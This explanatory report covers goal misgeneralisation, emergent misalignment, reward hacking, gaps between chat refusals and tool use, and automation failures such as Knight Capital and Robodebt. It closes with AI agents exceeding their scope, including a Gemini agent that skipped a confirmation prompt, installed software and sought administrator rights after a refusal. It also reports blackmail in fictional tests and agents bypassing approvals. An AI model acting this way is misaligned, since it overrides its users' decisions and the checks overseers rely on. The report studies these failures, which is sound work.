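Nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan served as a warning about the model. If the score had ordered treatment directly, the nurses would have had no alerts to complain about. Mass General Brigham had about 250 high scores a day. If each one had triggered treatment automatically and a drift alarm had gone unreviewed for a week until the next committee meeting, about 1,750 encounters would have led to treatment before anyone looked at the alarm.

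## When a capable model pursues the wrong goal

Hospitals use drift alarms and confidence thresholds to catch a model that has got worse at its task. This loss of skill is called capability misgeneralisation. But a model can also stay capable in a new situation while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in the same agent. The agent had to move through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time, earning a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that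 visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully round the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its own past rewards. The agent scored far worse than one moving at random.

When nobody is checking, an agent that gets stuck usually does less harm than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. A long task requires many steps to go right, so an incompetent agent tends to stall partway, while a competent one completes the wrong task. People waiting for a result will also notice a stalled task sooner than one that looks finished. This is less true of systems that can do damage in one step. For example, a sepsis score connected directly to drug orders can cause plenty of harm just by being inaccurate.

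Making a system more capable can make the second failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that predicts the results of its actions and separately estimates how good those results are. Better predictions make the system less clumsy, but if its estimates are biased, they also lead it more reliably to the wrong result. The treatment system that raised blood pressure while patients' kidneys failed would do more damage if it were better at raising blood pressure.

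### Goals that earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and the training algorithm makes the actions that earned reward more likely. The outcome is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Suppose developers reward a goal U, and V is some other goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives two conditions under which training may produce a system that pursues V:

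- In every training situation, the best policies for U are also the best policies for V, and the reverse.
- In some situation outside training, every policy that is best for V is very bad for U.

Suppose an agent is good at pursuing V everywhere. Under the first condition, it behaves perfectly by the standard of U throughout training, so it earns as much reward as an agent pursuing U. Under the second, it does very badly by that standard in the new situation. Developers can get this agent even if they specified the reward correctly.

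The proof assumes that training could return any capable agent that does well on the training situations, so it shows that the wrong goal is possible but not how likely it is. Real training algorithms favour some goals over others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect them to favour substitutes that depend on simpler features or bring reward more often than the intended goal. This is the underspecification problem applied to goals instead of predictions.

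### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places.

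The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent learned to deal with obstacles from the many different layouts but had no reason to prefer the coin.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and the normally trained agent only 3.63 percentage points more. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. A tester who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the agent had learned the right task imperfectly.

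Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. But the amount of variety needed is hard to predict. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, they trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region near the top right corner. The agents kept relying on location unless that region was quite large.

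The researchers also tested which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had learned. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated future reward. It gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and the highest just before the wall. The researchers then changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Run right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall", which means the agent and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

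In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

### A definition without desires

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation so that it applies to any learning system. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, would make it do the task well. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does what the goal requires without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent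 the goal internally or to want to achieve it.

In one example, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6, each with exactly two unknowns. In the samples, the computer asks for the unknown values and then answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

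In another example, an agent's success changed its situation. The agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. The researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was a good strategy. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

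Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are weak evidence of how common the failure is, because they designed many of them to produce it. They are also unsure whether their most realistic case, in which OpenAI's InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting, is an example of the failure. The model might have learned to be informative even when that is harmful. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the model may have learned what they rewarded.

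### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to change how it does one kind of task. Emergent misalignment is when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated this and extended it to wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. They asked the models 44 questions designed to bring out misconduct. When a user asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models fine-tuned on correct answers to the same requests did not become misaligned.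 Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also made models misaligned.

This differs from CoinRun because the researchers deliberately trained the model to behave badly, and only the spread of that behavior beyond the training topic was unintended. But the training data was similarly ambiguous, because a file of bad car advice fits both the narrow rule "give bad car advice" and the broader rule "act like a malicious character".

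*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the best evidence for this explanation, a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. When they presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, which changed the apparent intention behind it, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

Experiments on the models' internal activity support this. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models after strengthening single features. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small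 set of such patterns during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Wang and colleagues also fully suppressed misalignment in their insecure-code model by training it on only 200 harmless examples.

The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each result on eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out questions from the dataset's own subject. If r is the rate of misconduct before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

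Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.5, because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, between 0.079 and 0.306 for six other models, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

Both extreme results should be read with caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so ordinary error may account for part of its score. Qwen's apparent immunity may come from its unusual architecture, because the fine-tuning method changed only some of its components. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once.

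They also found that the short, eight-question test many studies use can miss the problem. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on that test, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The developers' reward is faulty here, unlike in CoinRun, but the habit can still carry over to new tasks.

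In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in training also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and less often on harder problems from LeetCode. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in regulations. Direct training on two sets of invented rules gave recall scores of about 52%. The best model trained only on historical regulations scored more than 15 points higher on both sets, though it had seen neither. Choosing the best of several versions makes the improvement look larger, but the skill clearly transferred.

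Training a model in good character beforehand doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b this training, then rewarded it on coding tasks where it could cheat. The paper then tested the model on new tasks whose checks contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. It still cheated despite the character training.

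The evidence that cheating leads to wider misconduct is more mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that it could exploit, it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that reward hacking in the company's own training environments produced emergent misalignment. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom looked for the effect outside such environments (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). A reader commenting on their post noted that the error bars were fairly wide and that misalignment rates were low on every test except one about framing a colleague.

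### Safety training in chat and behaviour with tools

Developers have mostly used conversations to train language models to refuse harmful requests. That training is consistent with two goals, "avoid causing harm" and "write a refusal when someone asks for something harmful in a chat". These goals can lead to different behavior when the model has tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in a chat version and in versions where the model had tools, such as one for retrieving patient records. For the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe tool call when given the matching request with tools. The last column shows how often this happened when the instructions included safety reminders.

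| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure doesn't mean that it chose its actions carefully. Part of the gap may also come from wording, because the tool versions explicitly named tools, unlike the chat versions.

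Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for runs in which a model refused in writing but also made a forbidden tool call, which anyone reading only the final messages would miss. They tested six leading models of early 2026 in 17,420 runs, most of them attempts to talk the model into misusing sensitive data. Even with explicit safety instructions, models did both in 219 runs, roughly one in 20 of the misuse attempts made under those instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

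Some of these runs may be less contradictory than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that came after all the tool calls, so a model could have opened the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. They consider this hard to reconcile with the 167 of the 219 runs that contained only one forbidden call, but a model that opened the records once and then refused would also make only one such call. It would still have opened records it should not have.

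Safety training in text transfers to tool use to some extent. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained small open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. In three of their experiments, this training reduced harmful tool calls but did not eliminate them, and the models kept using tools for legitimate requests.

The content of the training seems to matter more than its format. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. The Anthropic researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and used three test scenarios to measure how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

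The rate started at 22%. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced it only to 15%. Examples that also included the model's ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. Ordinary chats in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma worked just as well as that larger set, with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though they contained no tools and no temptations for the model itself.

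A low rate of misbehaviour on the test scenarios can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A later Anthropic post describes worrying behaviour in new simulated deployments, after results on the original blackmail tests had improved.

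### Error, ambiguity or a wrong goal

A sceptic can explain many of these cases without mentioning goals. Gopher had seen ten dialogues that all began with a question, so it copied the pattern. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent had learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, but nobody had told it whether colour or shape mattered, so this is hard to call a mistake.

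Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unclear concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal experiments lead researchers to read too much into what models do. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that existing explanations of emergent misalignment rely on "subjectively defined manipulations" of a model's internals, and asks whether the broad effect is surprising given how the original model represents the data.

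The word "goal" is useful if it predicts a model's behaviour in new situations better than the alternatives do, though the sceptics are right that it can suggest more than the evidence supports. Ordinary error should produce mistakes in many directions and weaken related skills, and a more capable model should make fewer of these mistakes. A wrong goal should leave skills intact and push behaviour in one direction. The agent following the bad partner fits the description of a wrong goal, while the same agent with its view upside down fits that of ordinary error.

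If ambiguous instructions cause the behaviour, clear ones should stop it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games where cheating was possible and could be detected. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, so ambiguity probably explains only some of the cheating.

It is harder to distinguish a fixed habit from a goal. One test is to change the surroundings and see whether the system finds a new route to the same result. Langosco and colleagues turned this into a calculation that compares how probable a path would be if the system were heading efficiently for some goal and if it were only reacting in fixed ways to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths leading to the goal's old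 location, and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers had constructed these paths by rule, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

When an agent makes a forbidden tool call, a simpler check is whether it recognised the request as harmful. If it did not, the call may be an ordinary error. Cartagena and Teixeira used a rough keyword search to sort the reasoning in 254 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsafe runs, and found that in 222 of them the model had identified the attack and then gone ahead. This rules out a simple failure to notice, but it doesn't establish a wrong goal. In one run, the model recognised a manipulation attempt, resolved not to go along with it, and then requested four production passwords and keys. Its stated reason was that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". Controls blocked the requests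 in that run, but the same calls would have gone through in the runs without controls.

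## What changes when outputs are carried out automatically

An organisation can turn a model's output into an action with a simple rule, such as "if the score is 9 or more, order antibiotics". If nobody has to approve the order, every mistake goes through unless an automatic check blocks it.

The expected number of errors that go through is

U = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of decisions, e is the error rate, and c is the share of errors that a person or another program catches in time to prevent the action. Here is U for a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day:

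| | 1% error rate | 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% caught in time | 10 | 40 |
| None caught | 100 | 400 |

Consider a model that produces 10,000 outputs a day with a 1% error rate, and a review that catches 90% of the errors, leaving 10 uncaught each day. If new data raises the error rate to 4%, uncaught errors rise to 40 a day. Without the review, they rise to 100 at the original error rate and 400 at the higher one. An organisation that drops the review while the error rate is 1% might decide that it can accept 100 errors a day. But the same shift in data would then add 300 uncaught errors a day instead of 30.

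The 90% is an illustration, and the share of errors that real reviewers catch has to be measured. The formula also leaves out how serious each error is and whether anyone can undo it. A wrongly archived email and a wrong drug dose both count as one error, but the user can restore the email in seconds.

Because U is an average, it also doesn't show how errors cluster. If each of the 10,000 decisions has its own independent 1% chance of being wrong, nearly every day brings between 70 and 130 errors. If instead each day has a 1% chance of a single fault that makes every decision wrong, the average is still 100 errors a day, but on average 99 days in 100 have no errors and on the remaining day all 10,000 decisions are wrong.

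### Speed and Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted 45 minutes. The software was ordinary code, not trained on data, so this case is about automation alone. The most detailed record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

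The faulty program was a router, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

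On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Nobody approved individual trades, but staff had several chances to step in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind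 when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, and removing it turned on Power Peg there too.

So people were watching and could have disconnected the router, but they lacked a quick diagnosis and clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The share of errors that people catch in time depends heavily on how fast the system acts. If someone needs ten minutes to understand a fault, a system that makes ten decisions an hour will make one or two more in that time. Knight's router made almost 900,000 trades in ten minutes. The SEC says that speed without suitable controls can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

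Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### One error in hundreds of thousands of cases

When an official misunderstands a rule, their colleagues may still apply it correctly, but software applies the same misunderstanding to everyone. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did this to people who had received welfare benefits. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) points out that the scheme used a simple rule and no machine learning.

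Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax records of annual income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. If the average was higher, the system asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported it. If they couldn't, the agency demanded money back.

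Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the other half. Their pay averaged $500 a fortnight over the year. They truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the system assigned $500 to each and treated it as undeclared income. Averaging works for people whose pay is steady all year and can fail badly for anyone else. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that data the departments already held contradicted the assumption of steady incomes.

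The agency had averaged annual figures before, but only after a compliance officer had tried every other way to get the real ones. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, who investigated for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, describe this older process in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. The officer asked the person for payslips, then generally wrote to the employer. The agency could investigate about 20,000 cases a year this way. The online system, launched in July 2016, sent out about 20,000 letters a week. It left people to find their own pay records, some of them six years old, and used the average if they didn't.

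Meers and colleagues observe that the method of calculation had not changed, but that the information going into it was "qualitatively different". The calculation had mostly used actual fortnightly pay, and now it often used averages. This is much like a distribution shift, even though nobody had trained a model. Meers and colleagues still regarded the debts as accurate on the information available, but the government later conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only from averages.

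Murray and colleagues report that the Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. This finding doesn't cover the whole scheme. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* also lists an earlier manual process and two later versions. In the online phase, it was mostly up to the people who received the demands to catch errors. Some had moved and never got the first letter, and others could no longer reach their old employer.

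According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. Carney instead counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. In June 2026 the court approved another $475 million in compensation. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

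IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer's summary of the inquiry's message: "There should have been a human in the loop". A human with the power to get the real payslips, as the old compliance officers had, could have caught the false debts. But a reviewer who only checked the software's arithmetic would have approved them, because the arithmetic was correct.

Automation explains how the agency could send so many demands, but people higher up chose the rule and kept it going despite warnings. Officials had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and tribunals repeatedly rejected the method. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and restarted it after the Ombudsman found that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled another department while the scheme was being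 prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

### Errors that build up over many steps

Each Robodebt demand came from one short calculation. An AI agent's task may take a hundred steps, with each step building on the last. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ:

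| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 96% | 66% | 2% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If unfamiliar data raises the error rate per step from 1% to 4%, the same change as in the first example, the share of runs without a mistake falls to about 2%. A test of single steps would show a drop in accuracy of only three percentage points.

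Real tasks rarely fit the formula exactly, partly because agents can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs half of them before they matter, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 61%. Errors also tend to cluster. If 1% of tasks confuse the agent at every step and the rest never do, it is right at 99% of steps, but it completes 99% of tasks instead of 37%.

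The formula also leaves out what happens after a mistake. Suppose an agent opens the wrong patient's record at step 40 of 100. It may carry out the remaining steps competently, but send messages and place orders for the wrong patient. A reviewer approving each step could stop the task at step 41.

### Actions that change the data

The risk formula given earlier, R_P(f), assumes that the distribution P stays the same whichever model is in use. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, but not for a hospital alert that leads to treatment. When predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, researchers call it performative prediction. The distribution then depends on the model, so P becomes P(f):

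R(f) = E_(x,y)~P(f) [loss(f(x), y)]

Changing the model now changes both its predictions and the cases used to evaluate it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower R(f). A model can be stable without being optimal.

Suppose a hospital model gives every patient of a certain type the same predicted risk, q. Without treatment, 30% of them would deteriorate. Nurses treat more of them when q is higher, so the share who deteriorate is 0.30 − 0.5q.

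1. The first model, fitted to untreated patients, predicts 30%. Nurses respond, and only 15% deteriorate.
2. The model now looks far too pessimistic, so the hospital retrains it and it predicts 15%. Nurses treat fewer patients, and 22.5% deteriorate.
3. The next model predicts 22.5%, and 18.75% deteriorate. After more rounds, the prediction settles at 20%, and 20% deteriorate.

The final model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but more patients deteriorate under it than under the first model, which looked inaccurate because its predictions led to treatment that prevented deterioration. The final model also doesn't minimize the average loss. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorates, 0 if not), the average is 0.160 at the final model's prediction of 20%, and it is lowest at 27.5%, where it is 0.149. A higher prediction leads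 to more treatment, so more patients have the same good outcome and are easier to predict.

A prediction is likely to affect the outcome more when software gives the treatment automatically than when nurses decide, because nurses also use what they see at the bedside. In this example, if each extra point of predicted risk prevented more than one point of deterioration, the predictions would swing further with each retraining instead of settling.

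### Zillow's home purchases

Acting on predictions can also determine which cases a company ends up with. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimated value, the Zestimate, for about 100 million homes. In 2018 it began buying homes for cash to renovate and resell, in a business called Zillow Offers. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, losing about $304 million, according to Michigan Public (2021). It then announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) gave "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices" as the reason.

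A company that makes offers based on a model can overpay even if the model is right on average. Suppose half of the model's estimates are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Owners who know roughly what their homes are worth will mostly accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company overpays for most of the homes it buys. A large buyer may also push up local prices, which then go into its model as evidence that homes are worth more. Both may have happened at Zillow, but the public record doesn't show how much either contributed.

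The record shows that people were closely involved in Zillow's pricing. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises how investors suing the company say it set prices. At first, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate for each home, and computer models then forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change. In February 2021, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert.

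The investors mainly blame a decision by people rather than the removal of oversight. They allege that Zillow missed its buying targets and then told managers to add "overlays" to the prices its algorithm and analysts suggested. The same court's later order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), puts these additions at up to 7% and reports that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also say that Zillow paid its contractors less, that many then refused work, and that unrenovated homes piled up while Zillow was exposed to any slowdown in the market.

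Zillow said it had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and would write down their value by as much as $569 million, or up to about $32,000 each. It planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000, and 7% of that average is $28,000. If the allegations are true, the overlays could account for much of the loss. The allegations remain unproven, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is due in September 2027.

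People at Zillow had time to intervene. The company bought about 105 homes a day that quarter, slowly enough for people to examine individual purchases, and managers could change prices or stop buying altogether, as they did in October. By contrast, Knight's staff had minutes to act, and Robodebt's online phase had no meaningful human check on individual debts.

### The case for automation

It is fair to compare software with people doing the same work, who also make mistakes. Suppose staff working without software would get 3% of 10,000 daily cases wrong, or 300. Software with a 1% error rate and no review makes 100 errors, so it is the better choice if the errors are equally serious. If the data changes and its error rate rises to 4%, it makes 400 errors and becomes the worse choice. The argument for running the software without review therefore depends on knowing that its error rate is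 still below 3%, which is hard to establish when the correct answers arrive late.

Review also takes time. At two minutes a case, checking 10,000 decisions takes about 333 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. Patients or claimants wait while this happens, and for some of them the delay does more harm than the occasional error would. Sepsis is an example, though the many false alarms from Epic's model weaken the argument for skipping review there.

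Other tasks happen too fast for a person to approve each action. The SEC credits automated trading with faster execution and some lower costs for investors, but nobody could approve 1,500 trades a second. The rule that Knight broke instead requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset limits.

The uniformity of automated errors also has an advantage, because an organisation that finds the fault can look for every case it affected. Once the Australian government stopped using income averaging, it could cancel all the debts based on that method. If hundreds of officials had each made different mistakes, someone would have had to review each file separately.

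Meers and colleagues judge another of the same Australian agency's automated systems much more favourably. For many years, people on benefits have entered their income for the past fortnight online or by phone, and software has calculated their payment without an official deciding. People need only recent figures, which they generally know they will have to provide, whereas Robodebt required payslips from years earlier that nobody had told them to keep, and filled the gaps with an average.

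## How AI agents exceed the scope they were given

Knight's router and the Robodebt software followed rules that people had written in advance. An AI agent's user usually describes the job in a sentence or two, and the agent has to infer what it may do. Unlike in goal misgeneralisation, the agent may be pursuing exactly the goal its user intended when it takes a step that nobody authorised.

A short task description leaves a lot open. "Tidy up the project folder" doesn't specify whether old drafts count as clutter, whether tidying includes deleting, or when the job is finished. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this vagueness from ambiguity, where a phrase has two clear readings and the user meant only one. For example, "clear my Friday" could mean cancelling existing meetings or just refusing new ones. Instructions can also conflict, as when a standing setting forbids something that today's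 request seems to need. They can also go out of date without anyone withdrawing them.

People have the same trouble when they delegate to each other, but a colleague knows a lot about the job that nobody wrote down and will often ask before doing something drastic. An AI agent may also disobey a clear instruction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a founder's production (live) database in July 2025, during an explicit freeze on changes.

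Access controls don't reliably keep agents within their scope, because agents often have far more access than their task needs, and having access to a system doesn't mean having permission to use it. People find it much easier to lend an agent their own account than to set up a separate one for each task. Wang and colleagues describe Amazon's Kiro agent, which was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but the agent bypassed that approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

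### Reading a request too broadly

A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. According to Wang and colleagues, Operator bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. The journalist had asked only for information, though buying eggs is a natural next step after finding them.

A more serious and unusually well-documented case happened at a university lab. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs it from system logs, command history and saved messages. The lab ran six agents. The main one, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had unrestricted command-line access. Another, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

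The lab's principal investigator asked both agents about a tool for software developers. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, the reviewing agent objected, and the investigator decided to wait. The reviewing agent then told the main agent in writing to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The main agent presented the tool as the solution to a real configuration problem. The investigator replied "continué" (Spanish for "continue"), meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started the installation in the same turn, before the investigator could answer.

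The first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt. The agent reran the command with an option that skips the prompt, which installed 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed its 17 original skills. It then installed a package for the whole computer, tried and failed to set up a login, and finally tried a command that needs administrator rights, which failed. At each obstacle it tried something more powerful instead of asking. The investigator noticed twelve minutes after the conversation began and told the agent to stop, which it did.

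The reviewing agent found the computer-wide package about 18 hours later, during a routine check, and removed it. It missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which were found only in a detailed audit days later.

Cuadros and Maiga accept that "continué" was ambiguous in that conversation. Still, one ambiguous word is weak grounds for reversing an explicit refusal from the same day. The lab's written instructions also conflicted, telling the agent to ask first about anything uncertain but also to "be resourceful before asking", and they didn't mention installing software. The refusal was only a message, so nothing in the computer enforced it.

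Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the enthusiastic thread was the deciding factor. They use the term "ambient persuasion" for cases where an unauthorised action follows ordinary material that was written for people and contains no request to an agent. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, because one incident can't establish what the agent would have done without the thread. The agent had recommended the tool before it saw the thread, which weakens the hypothesis somewhat, but the logs recorded nothing comparable in about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access.

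### Guessing the target and using a found credential

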